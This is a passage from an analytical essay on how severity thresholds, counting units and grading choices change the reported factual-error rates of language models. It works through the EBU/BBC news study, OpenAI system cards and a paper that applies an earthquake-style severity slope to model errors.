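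Comparing critical errors separately requires a smaller sample. By the same calculation, about 2,100 responses per model would be enough for the difference between 1 and 4 critical errors per 1,000 to reach the 95% level, although the approximation is rough for such small counts. The penalty total needs more responses because its parts partly cancel out. A gains 75 points on critical errors and 25 on major ones but loses 60 on minor ones, which leaves a gap of only 40 points to detect amid the noise.

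These sample sizes are probably too small, because errors tend to cluster. Lommel and colleagues note that translation errors are neither independent nor evenly spread, and that some errors trigger others. In the Galen study, 13 of GPT-5's 24 critical errors in the drug recipes were in one passage. Three of the ten passages contained 86% of the three models' critical errors in that book.

Suppose B's critical errors always came four to a response, in one of every 1,000 responses. B would still average 215 points, but its critical errors would contribute 100² × 1 = 10,000 to the variance instead of 2,500. The required sample would rise from 9,340 responses per model to about 27,400. Evaluators can allow for clustering by resampling whole answers, or whole groups of related questions, instead of treating each error as a separate event.

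Clustering also helps evaluators know where to look for critical errors. Zainaldin and colleagues found that the rarity of a passage's technical terms strongly predicted failure, with a correlation of −0.97. If evaluators know which questions are likely to cause critical errors, they can include more of those questions in the test and then adjust the results to match the mix users normally ask.

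## How much does the severity threshold change the headline rate?

Evaluators who distrust severity weights can instead choose a severity threshold and report the percentage of answers that contain an error at or above it. This percentage is easy to quote, but it can change severalfold with the threshold, and people who hear it often don't learn which threshold was used.

### News answers with issues: 45% or 81%

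*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free version of each assistant. Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

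They rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added its own slant. The ratings were no issues, some issues and significant issues. For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that "would not materially mislead the reader", and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least one issue of any size in 81%. Both figures include issues other than factual errors. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of the answers, and an answer with no direct sources counted as having a significant sourcing issue even if every sentence in it was true.

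The counts in the study's appendix let us look at factual accuracy alone. The first two columns below use the general accuracy question and exclude a separate question about direct quotes.

| Assistant | Significant inaccuracies | Any inaccuracies | Significant issue of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 13.9% | 50.1% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16.3% | 45.7% | 30% |
| Copilot | 18.4% | 45.3% | 37% |
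| ChatGPT | 19.9% | 51.5% | 36% |
| All four | 17.1% | 48.1% | 45% |

Gemini has the fewest answers with significant inaccuracies, but it drops to third when minor ones count too. It is by far the worst in the last column because 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue. Google, Microsoft and Perplexity could each cite a column in which its own assistant ranks first.

Some of these gaps are small. If the answers were independent, Gemini's lead over Copilot on significant inaccuracies would just pass the usual 95% test, and Copilot's lead over Gemini on all inaccuracies would not. But every assistant got the same 30 questions, so the answers aren't independent and even the first gap is uncertain.

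The trade site Journalism.co.uk ran the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The headline is about right, because 48% of the answers contained some inaccuracy. The 45% figure is close to this only by coincidence and doesn't support the headline, since it includes true answers with bad sourcing and excludes answers with only minor errors.

EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, which described assistants that were by then more than a year old, such as ChatGPT running GPT-4o.

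### Serious errors in two encyclopedias

The same problem arose in 2005, when the journal Nature compared science entries in Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. It sent pairs of entries on the same subject to experts, who weren't told which encyclopedia each entry came from, and got 42 usable reviews. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and the journal's news staff turned their comments into counts.

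Reviewers found eight serious errors, "such as misinterpretations of important concepts", four in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica. Each encyclopedia therefore had about 0.1 serious errors per entry. Counting errors of any severity, Wikipedia had about 3.9 per entry and Britannica 2.9.

Time later wrote that Britannica pointed to the minor errors as proof that it was more reliable, while Wikipedia took the study as something of a victory. Nature itself wrote that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) replied that a third more inaccuracies is a large difference, and that Nature had failed to distinguish minor inaccuracies from major errors. The second objection is odd, because Nature did publish a separate count of serious errors, on which Britannica had no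 lead.

The tie on serious errors is weak evidence that the two were equally good. With only eight errors, a 4–4 split is compatible with either encyclopedia making about five times as many serious errors as the other. The larger count is more informative but depends heavily on one entry. The reviewer of the articles on Dmitry Mendeleev found 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. Without those two articles, the gap would be 143 to 115, which would not be statistically significant at the 95% level even if the errors were independent.

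Britannica also disputed dozens of the alleged errors in its articles. One reviewer objected to its spelling of the Italian town Crotone, which Britannica defended with an official list of place names. Another wanted an article to mention that the 1935 Nobel Peace Prize was awarded in 1936, a detail Britannica had deliberately put in a different article. If neither counts as an error, Britannica's total falls.

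In its reply, Nature (2006) conceded that it hadn't checked its reviewers' claims and that counting them took "a modicum of judgement". But it pointed out that any mistakes by blind reviewers should have affected both encyclopedias alike. This is a good reason not to subtract only Britannica's disputed errors, since nobody had gone through Wikipedia's with the same motivation. It is a weaker defense of the totals. Counting all errors removes the need to separate minor errors from serious ones, but someone still has to decide whether a small flaw is an error at all, and that distinction is just as vague.

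### From wrong claims to wrong answers

Changing the unit of counting from claims to answers can move a rate as far as changing the threshold. If an answer makes *n* claims, and each has an independent chance *p* of containing a counted error, then:

share of answers with at least one counted error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the threshold counts only major errors and 1% of claims contain one, about 26% of 30-claim answers will contain at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰), assuming errors are independent.

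The formula is accurate only if errors are independent. With 30 claims per answer and 1% of them wrong, an answer contains 0.3 errors on average. If no answer ever had two, 30% of answers would contain an error. If errors always came in threes, because a model that picks the wrong person also gets the person's birthplace and job wrong, only 10% would. In the extreme case where every claim in a bad answer is wrong, the share is 1%. Evaluators who have labeled every claim should count the affected answers instead of using the formula.

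### What OpenAI's system cards count

OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes with each major model, show how easily threshold and unit get mixed up. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and an LLM judge with web access then marked minor and major factual errors. OpenAI defined the "hallucination rate" as the share of claims with an error of either kind and separately reported the share of responses with at least one major error, so the two measures differ in both threshold and unit. The figures come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

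| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two rates for gpt-5-thinking are almost identical because the second rate differs in two ways that nearly cancel. It counts only major errors, which lowers it, and it counts whole responses, which raises it. The similarity therefore doesn't show that nearly all the model's errors were major.

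The other two combinations can be estimated. If 4.5% of claims are wrong and 7.2 are right, an average response has about 7.5 claims. Assuming that every response has that many and that errors are independent, the formula gives these rates for gpt-5-thinking:

| | Any error | Major errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 4.5% (reported) | about 0.7% (estimated) |
| Share of responses | about 29% (estimated) | 4.8% (reported) |

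The estimates are rough. If errors cluster, fewer than 29% of responses contain an error, and more than 0.7% of claims contain a major one. Still, someone could plausibly describe the same model on the same prompts as wrong either 0.7% or 29% of the time.

The size of an improvement also depends on the measure. The share of claims that were wrong was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of responses with a major error was 78% lower. By the same estimate, the share of responses with any error was about 58% lower.

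The order of two models can also change. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims were wrong than of GPT-4o's, yet more of o3's responses contained a major error. This reversal probably comes from o3's longer answers rather than more severe errors. o3 made about 8.8 claims per response and GPT-4o about 7.8. Assuming errors are independent across claims, about 2.8% of o3's claims and 2.9% of GPT-4o's contained major errors. The differences are too small to rank the two models, but they show why it is a mistake to change the threshold and the unit at the same time.

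OpenAI later measured GPT-5 Thinking again to compare it with GPT-5.2. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, the newer card shows that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its responses had a major error. Since August 2025, the claim rate had fallen by three quarters and the response rate had risen by half. A more lenient grader would have lowered both rates. The pattern could instead come from longer answers, which offer more chances for a major error, or from a grader that called a larger share of errors major.

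OpenAI changed the test again for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and measured how often the new model made any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. The first measure, the "response-level hallucination rate", counts major and minor errors alike. OpenAI warns that the rates will be much higher than in ordinary use. Difficult conversations are a sensible way to compare two good models, but the results can't be compared with GPT-5's 4.8%, which came from ordinary conversations and counted only major errors.

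The choice of questions can change the headline rate more than either the threshold or the unit does. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* reports that GPT-5 got 0.8% of claims wrong on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, when it could search the web. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% wrong without the web. Both tests count all errors equally, so the difference does not come from how they weight severity.

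### Questions that the model declines

On short-answer tests like SimpleQA, the error rate also depends on how the scorer counts unanswered questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on this test. OpenAI o4-mini answered 99% of the questions and got 75% of all questions wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong, about a third as many errors. If only answered questions count, the improvement is much smaller, from 76% wrong to 54%.

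Both calculations are legitimate. The first measures how often a question gets a false answer, and the second measures how often an answer is false. The difference is just as large for newer models. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to 12.1% of the questions in a multilingual test and was unsure about 55.2%. If it answered all the others, about 27% of its answers were wrong.

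Some reports combine right and wrong answers into a single score. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net accuracy score. If the net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, a model with 60 right and 20 wrong out of 100 ties with one that has 45 right and 5 wrong, even though the first made four times as many errors. Subtracting is also a choice of weight, because one right answer then offsets one wrong answer, whatever the wrong answer was about.

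### Moving the line without changing the model

Stricter raters can change a published rate as well as a ranking. In the news study, journalists rated 31% of answers as having only minor inaccuracies. If stricter raters had judged the inaccuracies in one in five of those answers to be significant, the rate of significant inaccuracies would have risen from 17% to 23%.

That shift is as large as some real findings. The BBC ran an earlier round of the study with answers from December 2024. In its own ratings, the share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% in that round to 25% in the next. The assistants may well have improved, but a modest change in the journalists' threshold for a significant issue could have produced the same six-point drop. The BBC also used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second.

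The written definitions leave room for such a change. An error that would not mislead most readers but could mislead a careless one fits both levels. Graders may also apply standards that the definition doesn't mention. For example, ChatGPT claimed that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's conviction was quashed, when they had done so while his appeal was still under way. Many readers would call that a minor timing error, but the BBC journalist who evaluated the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and expected it to lead to an editorial complaint. That is a reasonable concern for a broadcaster, but it is about the effect on the police more than the effect on the reader.

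The EBU and BBC did more than most to keep the severity threshold consistent. They gave the journalists examples of each level, and project teams checked every significant issue to see whether it was clearly evidenced and correctly classified. This check could catch errors that journalists had graded too severely, but it was less likely to catch those graded too leniently, because the teams weren't asked to check all the minor issues in the same way. If the check had any net effect, it probably made the 45% figure a little too low.

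OpenAI had people check the LLM judge it used for GPT-5, and they agreed with 75% of its decisions about whether a claim was factual. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may be right, but disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with the 4.5% rate being measured, unless the sample contained an unusual number of doubtful claims. The system card gives no agreement figure for classifying errors as major or minor, although the response-level error rates depend entirely on that distinction.

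### Who gains from the choice

Developers who want a low number will generally prefer to count major errors as a share of claims, and critics will prefer to count all errors as a share of answers. But people don't always choose the figure that suits them. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers, so they had an interest in making the assistants look unreliable, yet they led with 45% when they could have led with 81%. The BBC had also headlined significant issues in its first round, so the threshold was in place before anyone saw the new results.

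The choice of threshold is more of a problem when someone makes it after seeing the results. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally good old one, using two thresholds and two units. The new model has about an even chance of looking better on each of the four measures. If the measures were independent, it would look better on at least one of them 94% of the time. The real chance is lower because the measures all count the same errors, but it is still above one half. A developer who publishes only the best of the four results will therefore usually report an improvement even if there has been none.

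Outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened. Developers can have good reasons to change a test, such as old questions becoming too easy, and nothing in OpenAI's cards suggests that it chose its measures to flatter its models. But when the measure changes between cards, readers have to trust that it wasn't chosen for that purpose. Developers could remove the doubt by naming the main threshold and unit before running the test, and by publishing the results for the other combinations too.

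### What to publish with a rate

Two published rates are comparable only if readers can check that they measure the same thing. For that, a report needs to state:

- the definition of each severity level, with examples close to the line and a description of the reader the graders had in mind
- which level is the threshold for the main figure, and whether the evaluators chose it before they saw the results
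- whether the rate is a share of claims or of answers, and how many claims an average answer contains
- whether missing sources, omissions and slanted wording count, or only false statements
- how the evaluators chose the questions, when they asked them, and whether the model could search the web
- who graded the answers, and how often independent graders agreed on severity as well as on truth
- how many questions the model declined, and whether those stay in the total
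- the number of errors at every severity level, so that readers can apply a different threshold or their own weights

A difference in questions or graders can make two rates impossible to compare. The safest remedy is to run the older model through the new test, as OpenAI did when it remeasured GPT-5 Thinking. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of responses had a major error. Comparing these rates with those in the original GPT-5 card would suggest that wrong claims fell by 82% while responses with a major error rose by 21%. Comparing them with the new measurements of the older model shows that wrong claims fell by 27% and responses with a major error fell by 21%.

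## Do models with the same error rate differ in severity?

Severity grades help people choose between models with equal error rates only if those models differ in how serious their errors are. Models A and B differ in this way, but they are invented. Wang looked for real cases among 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and reports that 85 of the 210 pairs have nearly the same error rate but clearly different severity. Most of the evidence for that figure doesn't hold up, but simpler counts in the same paper suggest that models with similar error rates can differ in severity.

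### A scale from 0 to 4

The models answered 10,000 questions that a language model wrote on eight subjects, including law, biology and finance. Each answer gets a score from 0 (correct) to 4 in steps of 0.5. A wrong middle name scores 1, a wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an answer based on the wrong person or law scores 3. An answer that presents an invention as fact, such as a court case that never took place, scores 3.5 or 4.

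The scale measures both how wrong an answer is and whether the model made it up. A nonexistent book scores 4 and the wrong law scores 3, though the wrong law could easily do more damage.

In the paper, fabrications were more common among severe errors than mild ones, but this is weak evidence that fabrications do more harm. The rubric reserves the top two scores for fabrications and the lowest ones for slips in an essentially correct answer, so much of the difference follows from the definitions. Three people sorted the errors by mechanism and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83. Retrieval mistakes, in which the model recalls a fact wrongly, made up 71% of errors scored 0.5 to 1 and 14% of those scored 2 to 4. The share of fabrications rose from 0% to 39% between the same two groups.

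Two LLM judges score each answer, and the final score is their average. If their scores differ by more than a point, a third judge scores the answer and the final score is the median. The judges agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.37 for a single judge and 0.55 for the average of two. They were also too harsh. A person who checked 340 answers with a score of 2 thought that 34% deserved 0 or 0.5. Some of these were correct answers that the judges had penalized for hedging, rounding or using a synonym.

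The highest scores were even less reliable. Going by the published rates, the judges in a pilot with 100 answers gave nine answers a score of 3 or more, and the human rater agreed on only two of them.

Human raters did better. Three of them scored 519 answers without seeing the judges' scores, and their average had an intraclass correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.66 for a single rater. This is encouraging given the low agreement in translation studies, but the sample was chosen to cover the whole range of severity, and agreement looks higher when the items differ a lot.

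### An index borrowed from earthquakes

Seismologists describe how quickly earthquakes become rarer as their magnitude rises with a slope called *b*. Wang applies it to severity scores:

log₁₀(number of errors scoring at least m) = a − b × m

If *b* is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each full point of severity. If it is 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so a larger share of them are grave. The estimate uses only errors at or above a cutoff:

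b = 0.434 ÷ (average score of those errors − cutoff + 0.25)

Two models count as matched if their error rates differ by less than 5 percentage points, and as different in severity if the 95% confidence intervals for *b* don't overlap. In the paper's clearest example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong answers 58.6% of the time, but *b* was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral, which would mean that DeepSeek's errors are more often grave.

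Wang also proves that the error rate doesn't determine *b*. The proof shows only that two models with the same error rate could differ in *b*, which A and B already show. Measurements are needed to tell whether real models differ this way.

### 186,521 human scores?

The count of 85 pairs is based on what Wang calls "human-consensus" scores for 186,521 answers. The LLM judges' scores alone give 31 pairs.

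The source of the human scores is unclear. At one minute per answer, each rater would have needed about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. People are known to have scored 519 answers, which came from only 15 of the models, about 35 answers each. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and 35 answers per model are far too few to estimate *b* precisely. The appendix that Wang cites for the larger set compares LLM-judge results on 4,000 and 10,000 questions and describes no human scoring.

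The headline example casts further doubt because its two values of *b*, supposedly based on human scores, match to the third decimal those in a table of LLM-judge results for 4,000 questions. The "human-consensus" scores may be judge scores adjusted to resemble people's, but Wang doesn't explain any such adjustment. The reference list also wrongly describes *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024), a biomedical benchmark, as a legal study by other researchers. The 31 pairs are better to examine because Wang publishes the numbers behind them.

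### Slopes over different ranges

Wang chooses a separate cutoff for each model, wherever the formula fits best. The choice affects the slope, *b*, because most models' errors don't thin out at a constant rate as the score rises. Ministral's *b* is 0.53 when fitted from a score of 0.5 upward, 0.80 from 1.5 and 1.12 from 2.5. That range is wider than the reported gap between Ministral and DeepSeek.

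On the full 10,000 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's slope is fitted from a cutoff of 0.5 and Ministral's from 2.5. The two slopes start at different cutoffs in 28 of the 31 pairs. Nineteen pairs include DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemma-2-27B, the only two models fitted from 0.5. One of these pairs is DeepSeek-V3.2 and its predecessor V3.1, with slopes of 0.60 and 0.94. When Wang fitted both from the same cutoff in a separate test, the gap shrank to 0.006, well within what chance could produce.

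The headline figures have the same problem. The error counts published for the 4,000 questions reproduce Ministral's 1.122 only with a cutoff of 2.5, and DeepSeek's 0.655 requires a cutoff of 1 or lower. From 1.5 upward, both slopes are about 0.8. The counts themselves tell a different story from the slopes:

| Errors per 1,000 answers | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 587 | 586 |
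| Score of 1.5 or more | 150 | 208 |
| Score of 2 or more | 69 | 100 |
| Score of 2.5 or more | 11.0 | 18.3 |
| Score of 3 or more | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Score of 3.5 or more | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The two models have the same error rate, but Ministral's errors are more severe. It made more errors that scored 2 or higher, although each model made 17 that scored 3 or higher.

Wang also counted pairs using one cutoff for all models and found 22 pairs at a cutoff of 1.5, 38 at 2.0, 27 at 2.5 and only 2 at 3.0, where few errors are left to compare. The first three counts have another problem, although they appear to support the claim well.

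### The missing second judge

For several small models, the second judge often failed to return a score. Phi-3.5-mini has two scores for only 95 of its 4,000 answers. This matters because averaging pulls extreme scores toward the middle. If the first judge gives an answer a 3 and the second gives it a 2, the answer gets 2.5, but with the first judge alone it would get a 3.

The effect of the missing scores is visible in the published counts. Judges seldom give half-point scores, so most scores of 1.5 come from averaging a 1 and a 2. Sixteen of the models have between 66 and 136 scores of 1.5 per 1,000 answers. The other five, all with 9 billion parameters or fewer, have between 4 and 40.

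With a shared cutoff of 1.5, those five models have slopes between 0.44 and 0.53, while the other models in Wang's comparison of cutoffs have slopes between 0.71 and 0.83. Llama-3.1-8B is a useful check because it is small but has the usual number of half-step scores. Its slope is 0.74, close to those of the larger models, so the gap seems to come mainly from how the answers were graded.

The relationship between model size and severity also depends on the cutoff, so it is hard to draw conclusions about size. Among the 14 models that use all their parameters for every word, the rank correlation between size and *b* is −0.56 with Wang's default cutoffs, which suggests that larger models have a greater share of grave errors. With a fixed cutoff of 1.5, the correlation is +0.84, which suggests the opposite.

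Wang's explanation is that the default cutoffs capture the gravest errors, while the fixed cutoff captures most errors. But in the table comparing the cutoffs, the default slopes for two of the three largest models, Seed-OSS-36B and Gemma-2-27B, are fitted from 0.5 and so include every error. When Wang increased the number of questions from 4,000 to 10,000, Seed-OSS-36B's cutoff moved to 2.5 and its slope rose from 0.57 to 0.90. The negative correlation depends on inconsistent cutoffs and the positive one largely on missing judges, so neither is good evidence of how severity relates to model size.

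The ranking by *b* also depends on having nine severity steps. When Wang merged them into seven, the new ranking correlated with the original at only 0.43, and with five steps the correlation fell to 0.16. Yet the rater in the pilot could reliably distinguish only six of the nine. Translation schemes, which have three or four levels, could not reproduce the ranking.

The number of matched pairs with different slopes also depends on the choice of judge. It is 7 using only the first judge's scores and 58 using the lower of the two judges' scores. Wang fitted *b* on easy questions to predict the number of grave errors on hard ones, but the prediction came within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models. Wang deserves credit for setting pass marks for several of these tests in advance and reporting the failures.

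### Counting grave errors directly

A basic weakness of *b* is that it doesn't reflect how many errors a model makes. On the 4,000 questions, the three models with the lowest slopes, which should be the worst, make only 4 to 7 errors scoring 3 or more per 1,000 answers. Gemma-3-4B has a middling slope but makes 63 such errors per 1,000 answers. Someone who wants to avoid invented court rulings would care much more about this error rate than about the slope.

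Wang makes this simpler comparison in an appendix, testing whether models with matched error rates differ in how many answers score 3 or more, and correcting for the large number of comparisons. The difference is significant in 58 pairs, about half of the 119 that are matched by the published error rates. With a threshold of 2.5 instead of 3, it is significant in 76 pairs.

Some models with similar error rates differ greatly in severity. On the full set of questions, Gemma-3-4B answered 55.8% wrongly and Mistral-Small-24B 56.4%, but Gemma had 371 answers with a score of 3 or more and Mistral had 41. Gemma is one of the five models with few half-step scores, so missing judges probably explain part of this ninefold gap.

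Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B make a cleaner comparison because both have the usual number of half-step scores. On the 4,000 questions, their error rates were 60.7% and 59.2%, and they had 39 and 13 answers, respectively, with a score of 3 or more. If the judges were right about only two in nine, as in the pilot, about 9 and 3 of these errors would be real, too few to be sure of a difference. Wang also found that judges were more often too harsh on wordy answers, so a wordy model could look worse than it is. People could check this pair quickly by grading only the 52 flagged answers.

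This is still the best evidence in the paper. It doesn't depend on a fitted slope, and it would be surprising if mistakes in judging explained all 58 pairs. But we can't tell from it how large the real differences are.

### Frontier models

Wang tested no proprietary models and excluded three reasoning models because a length limit cut off their answers. Studies of stronger models approach the question in other ways, but few compare severity at equal error rates.

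RxScribe Bench, the prescription test, uses a human-written answer key, so it avoids the problem of unreliable judges. Somil and colleagues count inventions by tier and also report an older measure, the share of filled-in values that were false. That share is almost the same for GPT-5.6 (8.9%) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 (8.8%), but GPT-5.6 made 600 errors in the most dangerous tier and Muse Spark made 446.

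Muse Spark made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 in all three tiers. The most dangerous tier accounts for 34% of GPT-5.6's inventions and 33% of Muse Spark's, so the mix is nearly identical. Their error rates match only because the older measure counts every false value separately, while the tiers count whole invented entries. The earlier comparison of GPT-5.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a similar total but fewer dangerous inventions, is a better example of the pattern Wang described.

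*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both hallucinated in 71% of their answers, with severe errors in 47% and 43% respectively. Even that small gap is doubtful, because GPT-5.1's severity figures came from keyword matching and Gemini's came from an LLM judge.

The same judge found severe errors in 75% of answers from LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with a slightly lower overall error rate than Gemini (67%). The severe rate can exceed the overall rate only because the overall rate came from keyword matching, which missed errors that the judge caught. LLaVA-NeXT's severe error rate was 32 points higher than Gemini's, but the judge was itself a Gemini model and may have been lenient toward Gemini's answers.

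Frontier models with similar accuracy can also fail in different ways. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5 got 81.4% of the details in bibliographic entries right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 80.4%. Of the three models tested, GPT-5 invented details most often (2.2% of fields) and Claude left them out most often (13.8%). The study doesn't grade severity, but a made-up page number is harder for a reader to notice than a missing one.

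Other studies make claims like Wang's with weaker evidence. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven models for social harms such as bias, and states that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst cases. Its main table doesn't support this. The two models with the closest average risk, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score 3.50 and 3.78 on the worst 5% of prompts. Ranking all eleven models by their worst cases instead of their averages swaps only these two.

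*Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) reports that models that behave similarly on the surface have different risk profiles, but its risk score counts phrases such as "go to the emergency room" without checking whether the advice is correct. A model that rightly sends someone with chest pain to hospital would score worse than one that says nothing useful.

A model can also lower its severity score by avoiding decisions. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 32 voice systems on calls where the way a person speaks should affect the response. The systems' rankings by severity-weighted risk and by accuracy had a correlation of only 0.48. One of the three safest systems, Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, had an accuracy of 9% and asked for clarification in 73% of the cases that called for protective action. Comparing models with equal error rates doesn't remove this problem unless they also answer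 about equally often.

The main obstacle to comparing the severity of the newest models' errors may be that they make so few. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 made no hallucinations or critical mistakes when tested in June 2026. Among the models tested in October 2025, OpenAI's o3 had nine hallucinations and no critical mistakes, while Qwen3-Max had one hallucination and two critical mistakes. The difference is suggestive, but two critical mistakes could easily be due to chance. Comparing severity among the best models will require harder questions or many more of them.

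## How could weights be derived from harm?

Under decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, an error's weight should be proportional to its *expected loss*, the harm it does on average. If an invented court ruling does 50 times as much harm on average as a wrong publication date, it should get 50 times as many penalty points. The model with the lower penalty total would then be the one whose errors do less harm.

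Most factual errors do harm only if somebody believes them and acts on them, so the expected loss has three factors:

expected loss = chance that the error goes unnoticed × chance that someone then acts on it × harm if they do

Suppose a chatbot states a drug dose that is ten times the correct one. The numbers below are invented and measure harm in units of one typical minor error.

| | Read by a pharmacist | Read by a patient |
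|---|---|---|
| Chance that the error goes unnoticed | 1% | 80% |
| Chance that the reader then acts on it | 50% | 25% |
| Harm if the reader acts on it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weight | 5 | 200 |

The wrong dose has a weight of 5 for the pharmacist, which is MQM's default for a major error, and 200 for the patient, which is eight times the default for a critical error. If the pharmacist copied the dose onto a hospital chart and 40 patients received it, the harm would be 40,000 and the pharmacist's weight would also be 200.

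A benchmark with a mixed readership needs to average the weights across its readers. If an error has a weight of 5 for pharmacists and 200 for patients, and one reader in ten is a pharmacist while the rest are patients, its average weight is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 200 = 180.5. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise argues that the value of an answer depends on its context, since making up an acronym's meaning is less harmful than making up an elevator's capacity.

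The first factor also means that a bigger mistake isn't always worse. A dose 1,000 times too high would do more damage if anyone took it, but most patients would be suspicious if told to take 500 tablets.

These factors are hard to estimate. If each of the three estimates could be double or half the true value, the weight could be eight times too high or too low, a wide margin when MQM's default scale only runs from 1 to 25. But a weight built from three estimates is easier to correct than a weight of 25 assigned directly, because a pharmacist who thinks colleagues would miss the error 5% of the time can change just that estimate.

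### Harm, annoyance and trust

An error that the reader notices still wastes time. Evaluators could add this lost time to the formula, but they should record it separately because the most annoying errors are often the least harmful. For example, a chatbot that says Mozart was born in 1956 irritates many readers but misleads almost none. Readers wouldn't notice a wrong but plausible dose until it had caused harm.

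Lost trust can reduce harm or increase it. If users catch a model making silly mistakes and start checking its answers, they will miss fewer serious errors. If they stop believing it and ignore a correct warning about a drug interaction, the silly mistakes have contributed to serious harm. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by only asking users how much they trust the model.

Weights also depend on whose losses count. Lommel and colleagues count the consequences of translation errors for translation companies and their clients as well as for end users. An embarrassing error about a celebrity may hurt a chatbot's developer more than a wrong dose that nobody traces back to the chatbot. A developer that weighted errors by its own losses would then give too little weight to the wrong dose. MQM's calibration measures a client's tolerance for errors, which also differs from harm.

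### Severity levels only give an order

Severity labels can't tell us how many times worse one error is than another, which we need to know to calculate expected loss. "Minor", "major" and "critical" form an *ordinal scale*, which ranks errors without showing how far apart they are. Adding up penalty points requires a *ratio scale*, on which 0 means no loss and 10 points mean twice as much loss as 5.

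Weights of 1, 5 and 25 imply that a major error is as bad as five minor ones and that a critical error is as bad as five major ones. No annotator made either claim. Someone who preferred weights of 1, 2 and 100 could agree with every label and still rank the models differently.

Safety engineers have a similar problem with *risk matrices*, tables that combine a rating for how often a hazard occurs with a rating for how bad it is. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) illustrates such a reversal with fuel leaks and a US military standard.

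The same thing can happen with factual errors. Suppose evaluators score frequency as 1 for fewer than 1 error per 1,000 answers, 2 for 1 to 10, and 3 for more than 10. They score severity as 1 for minor, 2 for major and 3 for critical, and multiply the two scores. With invented losses, the results might look like this:

| Error | Errors per 1,000 answers | Average loss per error | Matrix score | Expected loss per 1,000 answers |
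|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 50 | $1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | $50 |
| Wrong filing deadline | 2 | $500 | 2 × 2 = 4 | $1,000 |
| Invented court ruling | 0.5 | $10,000 | 1 × 3 = 3 | $5,000 |

The matrix ranks filing deadlines as the biggest problem, although the invented rulings cost five times as much. It also gives the rulings the same rank as the publication dates, which cost a hundredth as much. Cox found that matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. This is probably usual for language models, whose mild errors tend to be more common than their serious ones.

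A penalty total uses the actual number of errors instead of a frequency score, so it avoids the frequency half of this problem but not the severity half. Cox also points out that nobody can sort uncertain consequences into severity categories objectively. If a false claim will almost certainly do nothing but has one chance in 10,000 of killing someone, an annotator could defend calling it minor or critical, but wouldn't have to choose if they recorded the probability and the harm instead.

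### Asking people to trade one error for another

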